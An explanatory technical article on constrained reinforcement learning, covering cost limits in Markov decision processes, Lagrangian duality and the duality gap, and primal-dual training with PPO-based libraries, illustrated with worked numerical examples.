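# Keeping reinforcement learning agents within long-run limits with Lagrangian methods and state augmentation

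## What a long-run limit on an agent is

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep a second quantity under a limit. This quantity builds up as the agent works, and might be money spent, energy used, or collisions with people or furniture. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) lists electric grids, networking, robotics and finance among the applications. Two techniques are common in the field. Lagrangian methods subtract an adjustable penalty from the reward for each unit of the limited quantity. State augmentation adds information to what the agent observes, such as the current penalty per unit or the remaining budget.

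### The model

The usual starting point is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the process is in some state, such as the position and speed of a robot or the number of messages waiting in a queue. The agent picks an action and receives a reward that depends on both the state and the action. The process then moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives a probability to each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. A memoryless policy looks only at the current state and applies the same rule at every step.

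Some tasks run for a number of steps and then restart, and each run is called an episode. Other tasks go on indefinitely, so their total reward would be infinite. One remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 70 steps ahead counts for about half. The other is to score the agent by its average reward per step.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost for each state and action, and a limit d. In the most common version, which Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put first among seven, the task is to

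maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where rₜ and cₜ are the reward and cost at step t and E is the expectation, the average over everything that chance may bring. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit. Papers differ in sign. Paternain and colleagues, for instance, require a second reward to stay above a threshold, and multiplying that reward and its threshold by −1 gives the form above.

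A designer can set a limit in units they already understand. They could instead subtract some multiple of the cost from the reward and tune the multiple by hand. Paternain and colleagues object that no simple relation connects the multiple to the trained policy's cost, so finding a good multiple can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

An observer can check a prohibition such as "never enter that room" against each action as it happens. A limit on a total, such as "spend at most 40 a month", can't be checked from a single action, because whether a purchase of 5 exceeds the limit depends on the month's other purchases. If the limit is on an expectation, whether the policy meets it depends even on what the policy would have done in runs that never took place. No finite record can show that an agent has broken a limit on the long-run average, since any excess in the first million steps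 has no effect on an average over infinitely many.

The limit also applies only to the policy that training produces, so it doesn't restrict how much cost the agent accumulates while it learns. Wachi and colleagues classify algorithms by whether they aim for safety only once training has converged or during training as well.

### Two actions and a limit of 0.4

A problem with one state is enough to show what a limit changes. At each step, the agent chooses action A, which gives reward 1 and cost 1, or action B, which gives reward 0 and cost 0. Its average cost may be at most 0.4.

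The only two deterministic memoryless policies are always playing A, which has a cost of 1 per step and breaks the limit, and always playing B, which stays within the limit but earns no reward. A policy that plays A with probability p has an average reward of p and an average cost of p, so the best memoryless policy sets p = 0.4 and earns 0.4 per step.

Without a limit, randomness never helps in this way. If a policy chooses randomly between two actions, one of them is at least as good as the other, and the agent can always take that one. Here the better action is A, but always taking it breaks the limit. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that the optimal policy of a CMDP is in general random, and they test their algorithms on a two-action, one-state problem much like this one. An agent can also average 0.4 without randomness by repeating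 the pattern A, B, A, B, B, but it must then remember its place in the pattern, which the state does not record.

An optimal policy needs little randomness. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, proved that with one limit on average cost, and one state that stays reachable from all the others, the best policy is either deterministic or a choice between two deterministic policies, made at each step by a biased coin toss. For discounted problems with M limits, *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that some optimal memoryless policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one.

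Engineers may still want a deterministic policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives the example of a website that chooses at random what each customer sees, which is hard to explain and audit. But the post also shows that the best deterministic policy can fall short of the best policy overall by as much as the whole difference between the best and worst policies, and that deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

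A limit on expected cost can also let individual runs exceed the limit. For example, a fair coin might decide at the start of a run whether each play of A gives a reward of 2 or 1. The best policy plays A with probability 0.8 when the reward is 2 and never when it is 1. Its expected cost is 0.4 and its expected reward 0.8 per step, compared with a reward of 0.6 for playing A with probability 0.4 in both cases. But the runs with the higher reward have an average cost of 0.8, twice the limit, and the policy meets the limit only because the other runs have zero cost.

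This violates Bellman's principle of optimality, on which most of the theory of MDPs rests. Under that principle, whatever has happened so far, the rest of an optimal plan is optimal for the problem that starts at that point. In the rich case, the rest of the plan is not even permissible for that problem. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2023), in *ACPO*, conclude that dynamic programming, which finds a best policy by working backwards from later states, does not carry over to CMDPs. However, the problem arises because the limit applies to an expectation. According to the abstract of *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996), it does not arise in a model that applies the limit to each individual run.

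### The forms a limit can take

If the example runs for ten steps, a budget of 4 is again 0.4 per step. The policy that plays A with probability 0.4 uses 4 on average, so it exactly meets a limit on the expected total. But the number of times it plays A follows a binomial distribution. It plays A five or more times in about 37% of episodes, which puts them over budget, and one in eighteen episodes uses 7 or more.

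Whether this matters depends on what the cost stands for. If it is electricity and the bill covers thousands of episodes, episodes that use little make up for those that use a lot. If it is battery charge, 37% of the runs end with a dead machine. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a CMDP as offering "only statistical safety guarantees". Several other forms of limit exist for people who need stronger guarantees.

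A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad event. The event may be that the total exceeds a threshold, or that the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the first kind among its categories. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that robotics often calls for the second kind, such as a cap on the probability of a collision. They extended a training method to handle this kind and deployed the resulting policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone.

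Chance constraints and limits on expected cost are not equivalent, but with a suitable choice of cost, a limit on expected cost can imply a chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues give the standard argument that the probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps. Keeping the expected number at or below 0.05 therefore keeps the probability at or below 0.05 too. The limit on the expected number can be much stricter than necessary, because an episode with ten unsafe steps counts ten times in the expectation but only once in the probability.

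Conversely, a chance constraint does little to limit the average cost, because it ignores how far an episode exceeds the threshold. Suppose at most 5% of episodes may have a total cost above 4. The agent can then play A in all ten steps of one episode in twenty, and exactly four times in each of the others. This satisfies the constraint, but the expected cost is 4.3.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take account of the size of the excess. It is the average cost over the worst stated fraction of outcomes. For the worst tenth, the formula that Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, quote becomes

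CVaR(C) = the minimum over ν of ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / 0.1,

where C is the total cost of an episode. The minimising ν marks where the worst tenth begins, and the second term adds the average excess beyond that point. For the random policy ν is 6 and the CVaR is about 6.7. A CVaR of at most 4 would guarantee both that the expected cost is at most 4 and that no more than a tenth of episodes exceed 4.

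An almost-sure constraint requires the total to stay within the budget with probability one. Sootla and colleagues give landing an aircraft as an example where a probability of 0.99 may not be enough.

State-wise constraints impose a condition in every state the agent visits rather than limiting a total. Examples are staying in lane or below a peak temperature. An observer can check these constraints one step at a time. Wachi and colleagues also describe a looser constraint, which caps the expected cost of each step. The random policy meets a cap of 0.4, although any single play of A costs 1.

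The table applies each form to the example. Its last column gives the highest expected reward over ten steps for a policy that plays A with the same probability at every step.

| Form of limit | Requirement | Random policy (A with probability 0.4) | Best reward at constant probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | Expected cost at most 4 | Meets it: 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Long-run average | Cost per step at most 0.4 over an endless run | Meets it: 0.4 | 4.0 per ten steps |
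| Chance | Cost above 4 in at most 5% of episodes | Breaks it: 37% | 2.2 |
| CVaR | Average cost of the worst tenth at most 4 | Breaks it: 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Almost-sure | Cost at most 4 in every episode | Breaks it | 0 |
| State-wise | Cost at most 0.4 in every step | Breaks it whenever it plays A | 0 |

Wachi and colleagues observe that stricter forms usually reduce reward, and the last column is consistent with this. But most of the loss occurs because a policy with a constant probability doesn't account for how much of its budget it has already used. An agent that counts how often it has played A can play it four times and then stop. It earns 4 in every episode and meets the expected, chance, CVaR and almost-sure limits, which is why policies that take their remaining budget into account are attractive. Only the state-wise limit still holds its reward to zero, because that limit forbids A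 outright.

### Discounted and average limits

In much of the literature, the limit applies to discounted cost, but the people who run a system often care about its average cost over months of operation. A policy can meet the discounted limit and still far exceed the average one. With γ = 0.99, the discount weights 1, γ, γ², ... add up to 100, so an average cost of 0.4 per step corresponds to a discounted total of 40. If the agent in the two-action problem plays B for 92 steps and A forever after, its discounted cost is 100 × 0.99⁹², or 39.7, which is within the limit. Its long-run average cost is 1, which is 2.5 times the average limit.

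The reverse also happens. An agent that plays A for 51 steps and then B forever has a discounted cost of 40.1, just over the limit, but a long-run average cost of zero.

A policy with a constant probability of A cannot create this gap, because the gap requires expected costs that change over time and this policy's expected cost is the same at every step. In a larger problem, a memoryless policy can create the gap if low-cost states lead to high-cost ones, as when a machine runs without maintenance until it begins to fail. Agnihotri and colleagues warn that discounted costs push training towards policies that are safe only in the short term. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) cites that work for the point that a bound on discounted cost does not necessarily enforce the corresponding bound on average cost. With an average limit, the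 designer also doesn't have to choose a discount factor or an end point for a task that has neither.

Raising γ narrows the gap in principle. For any one memoryless policy, if the process keeps returning to all its states and does not cycle, the discounted cost multiplied by (1 − γ) approaches the average cost as γ approaches 1. In practice this may not be enough. On simulated robots, Agnihotri and colleagues' method for average limits did better than constrained policy optimisation, an established method for discounted limits, run with a large discount factor. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from discounting.

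### Origins, and a case from wireless transmission

The framework is older than its use in machine learning. Agnihotri and colleagues trace planning under constraints back to work by Manne in 1960, and Beutler and Ross already had communication and computer systems in mind in 1985. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which followed a decade of work on the theory. Its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as minimising delays and maximising throughput. Many of the problems came from telecommunications. Altman explains in his survey chapter *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that some networks of the time had contracts with their users to keep delay and data loss within agreed bounds for a whole session.

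Wireless transmission is a good example because reducing delay takes more power. Djonin and Krishnamurthy (2007), in *Q-Learning Algorithms for Constrained Markov Decision Processes With Randomized Monotone Policies*, studied a transmitter with several antennas and a buffer of data waiting to be sent. The state is the amount of data in the buffer, the incoming traffic and the channel quality. The action is the number of bits each antenna sends in the next time slot. The aim is to minimise average power while keeping average delay below a limit the user sets.

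In their model, for a given channel quality and error rate, the power needed to send n bits in one slot is proportional to 2ⁿ − 1. Sending four bits at once takes 15 units, while sending two bits in each of two slots takes 6. Spreading data over more slots therefore saves power, and waiting for a better channel saves more, but both add delay. The delay limit applies to the long-run average, so no single slot can break it by itself.

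The engineer can also reverse the problem and minimise delay subject to limits on power. Zadorojniy and Shwartz (2005) describe a version with limits on both average and peak power. The average limit applies over the long run and the peak limit applies in every slot, so one radio can be subject to two of the above forms of limit at once.

Like the answer to the two-action problem, the solution that Djonin and Krishnamurthy describe is a random mixture of two deterministic policies. Both policies send more when the buffer is fuller. Each minimises power plus a fixed weight times delay, and they differ only in that weight. Djonin and Krishnamurthy tested learning this solution in simulation.

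## Replacing the limit with a price

The two policies that solve the wireless problem each minimise power plus a fixed weight times delay, so the weight acts as a price on delay. Lagrangian methods extend this idea to any CMDP by replacing the limit with a price λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, on each unit of cost. The resulting problem has no constraint, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm applies. At the best price, the calculation gives exactly the reward of the best policy within the limit, but it often does not determine which policy earns that reward.

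### The Lagrangian

Let R(π) and C(π) be the expected total reward and cost of a policy π. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

It subtracts λ for each unit by which expected cost exceeds the limit, and adds λ for each unit below the limit. Because both totals are sums over steps, the charge can move inside the sum:

L(π, λ) = E[(r₀ − λc₀) + γ(r₁ − λc₁) + γ²(r₂ − λc₂) + …] + λd.

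The last term is the same for every policy, so at a fixed λ the best policy is the one that maximizes a new reward, r − λc. Finding it is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this reward for agents that observe only part of the state. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) use it to train a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm for problems without constraints. If there are several costs, each has its own λ.

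The original constrained problem can be recovered from the Lagrangian by choosing the policy first and then the λ that makes L as low as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound. If it meets the limit, the minimum of L is R(π), at λ = 0. The policy with the highest minimum therefore solves the constrained problem. Lagrangian methods reverse the order, fixing λ first and then looking for the best policy for that λ.

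### The dual function

The dual function gives the best value at each price:

D(λ) = the maximum over π of L(π, λ).

D is never below P*, the reward of the best policy that meets the limit. That policy's cost is at most d, so at any λ its Lagrangian equals P* plus a term that is zero or positive. D is the maximum of the Lagrangian over all policies, so it is at least that large.

D is also convex. For a fixed policy π, L is a straight line in λ with slope d − C(π). At each λ, D equals the highest of these lines, so it can only bend upwards. Every local minimum of a convex function is a global minimum, so a search that keeps moving downhill ends at the lowest value. The search has one variable per limit, however complicated the policy is. But Paternain and colleagues point out that evaluating D at even one value of λ requires solving a reinforcement learning problem, which is not convex.

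The lowest value of D is the tightest of these upper bounds, and its distance from P* is the duality gap.

The bound can be used at any price λ to judge an agent. If a policy meets the limit and earns 0.38, and D(λ) is 0.41 at some λ, then no other policy that meets the limit can earn over 0.03 more. This check depends on a thorough maximisation, because an algorithm that stops at a mediocre policy underestimates D(λ), and the estimate may fall below P*.

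In the two-action problem, a policy that plays A with probability p has reward p and cost p per step, so

L = p − λ(p − 0.4) = (1 − λ)p + 0.4λ.

The best choice is p = 1 if λ is below 1 and p = 0 if λ is above 1. This gives D(λ) = max(1 − λ, 0) + 0.4λ.

| Price λ | Best policy at that price | Its reward | Its cost | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | Always A | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
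| 0.99 | Always A | 1 | 1 | 0.406 |
| 1 | Every policy ties | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.4 |
| 1.01 | Always B | 0 | 0 | 0.404 |
| 2 | Always B | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The lowest value is 0.4, which is also the reward of the best policy within the limit, so the gap is zero.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the multiplier at the optimum as a shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable value improves as the constraint loosens. Here, raising the limit from 0.4 to 0.5 lets the agent play A half the time and adds 0.1 to its reward, so λ = 0.1/0.1 = 1. If the limit were above 1, the agent could always play A, so raising the limit further would add no reward and the optimal λ would be zero.

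### Why the gap is zero

Standard theory guarantees a zero gap for convex problems that satisfy the Slater condition, which requires some policy to meet every limit with room to spare. But a CMDP is not convex in the policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 for passing through two doors in a row, and the episode ends if it declines either one. A policy that always passes earns 1, and one that always declines earns 0. Averaging their probabilities gives a policy that passes each door with probability 0.5. Its expected reward is 0.25, whereas in a convex problem it would be at least 0.5, the average of the two policies' rewards.

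The difficulty disappears if one describes a policy by how often each state and action occurs under it. This description is the policy's occupancy measure:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The quantity ρ(s, a) is the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Expected reward is the sum of r(s, a)ρ(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. Expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in ρ.

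Not every set of shares is possible, because an agent can't be in a state more often than it arrives there. For every state s,

Σ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′)ρ(s′, a′).

The left sum is over actions a, and the right sum is over previous states s′ and actions a′. μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. These equations and the limit on cost are also linear, so the CMDP is now a linear program, which is a convex problem. Dividing a solution's ρ(s, a) by its total for state s gives the probability that the corresponding memoryless policy takes action a in s.

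In the door example, averaging the occupancy measures differs from averaging the probabilities. Under the averaged measure, the agent reaches the second door in half the episodes and always passes it. The policy that matches this measure therefore passes the first door with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 1, and it earns 0.5, as convexity requires.

With finitely many states and actions, linear programming theory shows that the gap is zero whenever some policy meets the limit. Paternain and colleagues proved the same result for continuous states and actions, such as positions and forces. They assume that rewards and costs are bounded, that the Slater condition holds, and that the policy can be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state.

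Their proof is based on how the best reward changes with the limit. Suppose π₁ is the best policy for the limit d₁ and π₂ for the limit d₂. Some policy has the average of their occupancy measures, so it meets the average limit and earns the average reward. The best policy for the average limit earns at least as much, so the graph of best reward against limit has no dents. This means a straight line can touch the graph at the actual limit without passing below it anywhere, and the slope of that line is the best λ. If the graph had a dent there, the line would rest on the dent's edges, and the gap would be the line's height above the graph at the actual limit.

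The Slater condition also keeps the price from growing without bound. Let π̂ be a policy with room to spare and λ* the best price. With a zero gap, P* equals D(λ*), which is at least R(π̂) + λ*(d − C(π̂)). Rearranging gives

λ* ≤ (P* − R(π̂)) / (d − C(π̂)).

For the policy that always plays B, this is 0.4/0.4 = 1, which is exactly the right price. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* also derives an explicit upper bound on λ*.

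A designer who allows no collisions loses this protection, because no policy can stay below a limit of zero. If the limit in the two-action problem is 0, then D(λ) = max(1 − λ, 0), and every λ ≥ 1 minimizes D. The duality gap is still zero, but nothing lowers λ if it grows too large.

### The error left by a neural network

In practice a neural network represents the policy, and it can't represent every rule. Paternain and colleagues call a family of policies ε-universal if, for any policy, some member of the family stays close to it in every state: the differences in the probabilities of the actions add up to at most ε. Small errors could in principle build up over an endless run, but discounting limits their effect on the occupancy measure to ε/(1 − γ). With one limit, the lowest value of the dual function then falls short of P* by at most

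(Bᵣ + λ′B꜀) ε/(1 − γ),

where Bᵣ and B꜀ are the largest possible reward and cost per step, and λ′ is the best price for a slightly tighter limit. In the two-action problem with γ = 0.99, the discounted limit and the best reward are both 40. A network with ε = 0.01 would lower the dual value by at most 2.

Paternain and colleagues illustrated this with an agent that crosses a grid by one of two bridges and must avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they found the exact best path at each price, and shrank more slowly when they took a single step of policy improvement instead. It widened when they merged neighbouring cells into blocks and made the policy act the same way throughout each block. With very large blocks, the agent could not learn a successful policy.

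*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) proves a similar almost-zero gap, under a technical condition, for a family of risk measures that includes CVaR.

These results have two weaknesses in practice. The first, which Paternain and colleagues acknowledge, is that most networks in use are not universal in their sense, because they output only the mean of a distribution over actions, and sometimes its variance. A bell curve around one action can't divide its probability between two distant ones. The second is that the bound applies to the dual value, not to the reward of any policy the network can represent. Suppose a network can represent only "always A" and "always B". Its dual function is the same as before, because at every price one of these two policies is best. The lowest dual value is therefore still 0.4, but the only policy that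 meets the limit earns nothing.

### The right price can leave the policy open

At λ = 1 in the two-action problem, the priced reward is zero for both actions. Every policy is therefore a best response, meaning a best policy at that price, including the one that plays A with probability 0.4. An algorithm that solves the priced problem perfectly may return a policy that always plays A, at 2.5 times the permitted cost, or one that always plays B and earns nothing. Changing the price slightly doesn't fix this. At λ = 0.99, the dual value is within 0.006 of the optimum, but the only best response is to play A all the time.

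No other fixed reward would make the random policy the only optimal one either, since randomness never helps without a limit. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that a reward depending only on the current state and action can't express every goal in a class of problems that includes CMDPs.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such ties are common. When the gap is zero, every optimal policy of the constrained problem is a best response at λ*. But the priced problem is an ordinary MDP, so it always has a deterministic best policy. If the constrained problem requires randomness, the priced problem must therefore have at least two best policies, one random and one deterministic. An optimal policy for the constrained problem must also use exactly the permitted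 cost (unless λ* is zero), and maximising r − λ*c does not enforce this. According to Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, finding such a policy among the best responses is in general as hard as solving the original problem. They demonstrate the failure on a task in which an agent must divide its time between places it monitors.

The 2019 theorem bounds how far the dual value ends up from P*. It doesn't bound the cost or reward of the final policy, although it is commonly read that way. In that paper, Paternain and colleagues describe the constrained and priced problems as equivalent when the gap is zero, and in the abstract they use the theorem to claim "convergence to the optimal solution". Two years later, the same four researchers wrote that the two problems are not equivalent and that dual methods do not in general converge to optimal policies.

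In a recent paper, Girstl and colleagues still draw the stronger conclusion that, given unlimited data, Lagrangian training is "guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy" because CMDPs have a zero gap. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) similarly infers convergence to the optimal solution from a proof that the gap is approximately zero. The two-action problem is a counterexample to both inferences. Except when exploring at random, Girstl and colleagues' agents always take the action whose priced value is highest, so in that problem they would play only A or only B at any fixed price other than 1.

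The conclusion does hold if the best response at λ* is unique, because that response must then be the optimal policy. Lu and colleagues make it unique by adding a small bonus for randomness to the reward. Without uniqueness, a zero gap is still good evidence about the best achievable reward, but anyone who wants to deploy a policy has to measure that policy's cost.

### Problems with a gap

The argument from occupancy measures assumes one fixed set of transition probabilities. Designers who train in simulation may want the limit to hold for a range of probabilities, because the real machine could behave differently from the simulated one. Robust constrained reinforcement learning scores each policy by its worst-case reward and its worst-case cost over that range. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a two-state example to prove that the duality gap can be positive in this robust setting (*Rectified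 Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*).

In the example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step at home and 0 for each step away, but it must spend some time away. At home it can stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave fails with probability p, which can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. After one step away, the agent always returns. The discount factor is 0.5. The worst case for the reward is p = 0.25, because the agent then leaves most often, while the worst case for the time away is p = 0.75.

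Suppose the discounted number of steps away must be at least 0.1. In the form used for costs, each step away costs −1 and the limit is −0.1. By Ma and colleagues' formulas, the best memoryless policy tries to leave with probability 0.42 and has a worst-case reward of 1.727, while the lowest value of the dual function is 1.755. The gap is about 1.6% of the reward. (Their printed gap of 21/22 comes from requiring 1 instead of 0.1, but no policy in the example can guarantee more than 2/9.)

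The agent could toss a biased coin before each episode, always staying home in 55% of episodes and always trying to leave in the rest. The dual value is the average of these two policies' worst-case scores, weighted by how often each is used. If p were known, a memoryless policy could reproduce the occupancy measure of this mixture. It would try to leave with probability 0.37 if p were 0.25, and 0.42 if p were 0.75. A single policy can't do both, so the average of occupancy measures can't be converted back into a policy. Ma and colleagues note that earlier work restored a zero gap by changing the problem so that the agent draws a deterministic policy at random at the start of each round.

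Rectified Robust Policy Optimization keeps the original constrained problem and doesn't use a Lagrange multiplier. At each iteration, it estimates the current policy's worst-case reward and costs. If a cost exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance, the next update aims only to reduce that cost. If all limits hold and the reward matches or beats the best so far, within the same tolerance, the algorithm saves the policy and makes its reward the new target. Otherwise, the next update aims to increase the reward.

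After T iterations, the saved policy's shortfall in reward is of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to the width of the range of transition probabilities. The tolerance on the limits has the same form. More training doesn't remove the second term, so the guarantee is most useful when the simulator is already close to reality. The first version of the paper omitted this term, and a public review discussion exposed the error. Ma and colleagues caution that a method with prices can still converge to the best policy even when the gap is positive.

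A gap can also appear when the transition probabilities are known, if the limit applies to something other than a sum. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) limits the highest cost in an episode. In its example, the agent can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expected peak may be at most 0.4. The Slater condition holds because stopping at once costs nothing. A memoryless policy may continue with probability 0.8 at each step, which earns about 25.7. The lowest value of the dual function is 64.8, at a price of 152.

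Mukhopadhyay and colleagues replace the priced reward with a rule that trains on either the reward or the peak cost, whichever is currently worse on a common scale. In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, this rule kept the peak within the limit and earned more reward than a method with prices, which exceeded the limit. The experiment doesn't establish that the duality gap caused the difference.

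In the two-action example, however, the gap arises because a memoryless policy can't take into account whether the agent has already continued. Once it has, the peak is already 0.5 and continuing again can't raise it, but the memoryless policy still stops a fifth of the time. An agent that remembers its first choice could continue with probability 0.8 at the first step and, if it does, keep continuing forever. Its expected peak is still 0.4, and it earns 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4 = 64.8, the full dual value.

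## Training the policy and the price together

No one knows the best price in advance, and searching for it one value at a time takes a lot of computation. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks at 25 fixed prices between 0.1 and 10. They trained ten times at each price on each task, for a total of 2,000 runs at about 23 processor-core-hours per run. The price that met the limit depended on both the task and the value of the limit.

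Primal-dual training searches for the price λ during a single run by updating the policy and λ in turn. The slope of the dual function is the limit minus the cost of the best policy at that price, so λ should rise when the current policy's cost is above the limit and fall when it is below.

### The loop

Most implementations build on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm. Policy-gradient algorithms run the policy, use the results to estimate how each weight in the policy network affects the expected reward, and adjust the weights to increase it. PPO does this using each action's advantage, which is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy collects on average from the same state. A second network, called the value network or critic, predicts that average. PPO makes actions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less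 likely. Because it reuses each batch of data several times, it also removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, usually 20%, before collecting new data.

With a multiplier, the loop has six steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost of every step. A batch of 20,000 steps holds 20 episodes of 1,000 steps.
2. Average the total cost of these episodes to get an estimate Ĉ.
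3. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is the learning rate for the price.
4. Compute a reward advantage Aᵣ and a cost advantage A꜀ for every action, and combine them into (Aᵣ − λA꜀)/(1 + λ).
5. Update the policy with PPO, using the combined advantage, and update the value networks.
6. Discard the batch and start again.

The maximum in step 3 keeps λ from going negative. A negative λ would reward the agent for incurring cost. The code of OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, also updates λ before the policy. The explanatory text in its *Lagrangian Methods*, however, puts the λ update after the policy update. Updating λ first lets the policy respond to the latest cost measurement one batch sooner.

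### One update with documented settings

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of another library, gives an example with a limit of 25, a starting λ of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and an observed episode cost of 50. The rule in step 3 gives

λ = 0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876.

But SafePO updates λ with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of recent gradients by a running estimate of their typical size. On the first update the two are equal in size, so λ moves by almost exactly the learning rate, however large the excess, and rises to only 0.036.

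In the next policy update, the cost advantage has 47% of the weight in the combined advantage under the plain rule (λ = 0.876) and 3.5% under Adam (λ = 0.036). If the cost stays at 50 for ten updates, λ reaches about 8.75 under the plain rule and 0.35 under Adam. Adam also responds late when the cost falls, which contributes to overshoot. With its usual settings, if the cost drops to 20 after a long spell at 50, λ keeps rising for about 17 more updates.

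In OmniSafe the user names the optimiser in a configuration file. The comment in its code gives the plain formula, which is correct only for plain gradient descent. Spoor and colleagues print the same formula, with the same rate of 0.035, but they trained with OmniSafe, so the size of their steps also depended on the optimiser. An engineer can check the actual step size by printing λ after the first update.

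### Separate value networks and rescaling

A single value network can predict the priced reward r − λc. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) uses this design, which leaves the underlying algorithm almost unchanged, but every change in λ makes the network's predictions out of date. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate networks for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly.

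In SafePO's example, a cost of 50 over 1,000 steps is 0.05 per step, or a discounted total of about 5 with γ = 0.99. If λ jumped from 0.001 to 0.876, a single network's predictions would be too high by about 0.875 × 5, or 4.4. Separate networks for reward and cost avoid this error because a policy's expected reward and expected cost don't depend on λ.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the policy updates from growing with the price. Stooke and colleagues observed that a large λ can otherwise change the policy network so much that learning becomes unstable. The division gives reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. The best policy at a given price stays the same, because the division only multiplies the objective by a positive constant. OmniSafe and SafePO both include it. If Adam also trains the policy network, its normalisation already cancels most of the effect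 of a constant factor, so the division matters mainly when λ changes quickly.

Neither device removes the dependence on units. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best price also becomes 10 times larger, and the starting λ and its learning rate must both be multiplied by 10. To avoid this, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient at each update to the length of the reward gradient, so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1 in any units. On a simple navigation task, their learning curves were nearly identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10. With this rescaling, the effective price is λ times the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so λ itself is no longer the shadow price.

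### Which cost moves the price

The usual training loop uses two versions of the cost. The price update uses the undiscounted total for an episode, which is the quantity the limit applies to. The advantages use discounted cost, typically with γ = 0.99, because discounting makes them less noisy. Tessler and colleagues call the discounted cost a guiding penalty. Their proof that training ends within the original limit assumes that every policy that locally minimises the discounted cost also meets that limit. A robot with a limit on average torque minimises both the discounted and undiscounted cost by using no torque.

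The mismatch is a problem when costs arrive late. With γ = 0.99, a collision 500 steps after the action that caused it gets less than 1% of its full weight in that action's advantage. The price may then rise for a long time with little effect on the behaviour that causes the collisions. OmniSafe has separate discount factors for reward and cost, so an engineer can raise the cost discount factor alone.

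Updating λ with the discounted total without converting the limit is a worse mistake. In the SafePO example, the discounted total is about 5, far below the limit of 25, so λ would fall to zero even though every episode's undiscounted total cost was twice the limit.

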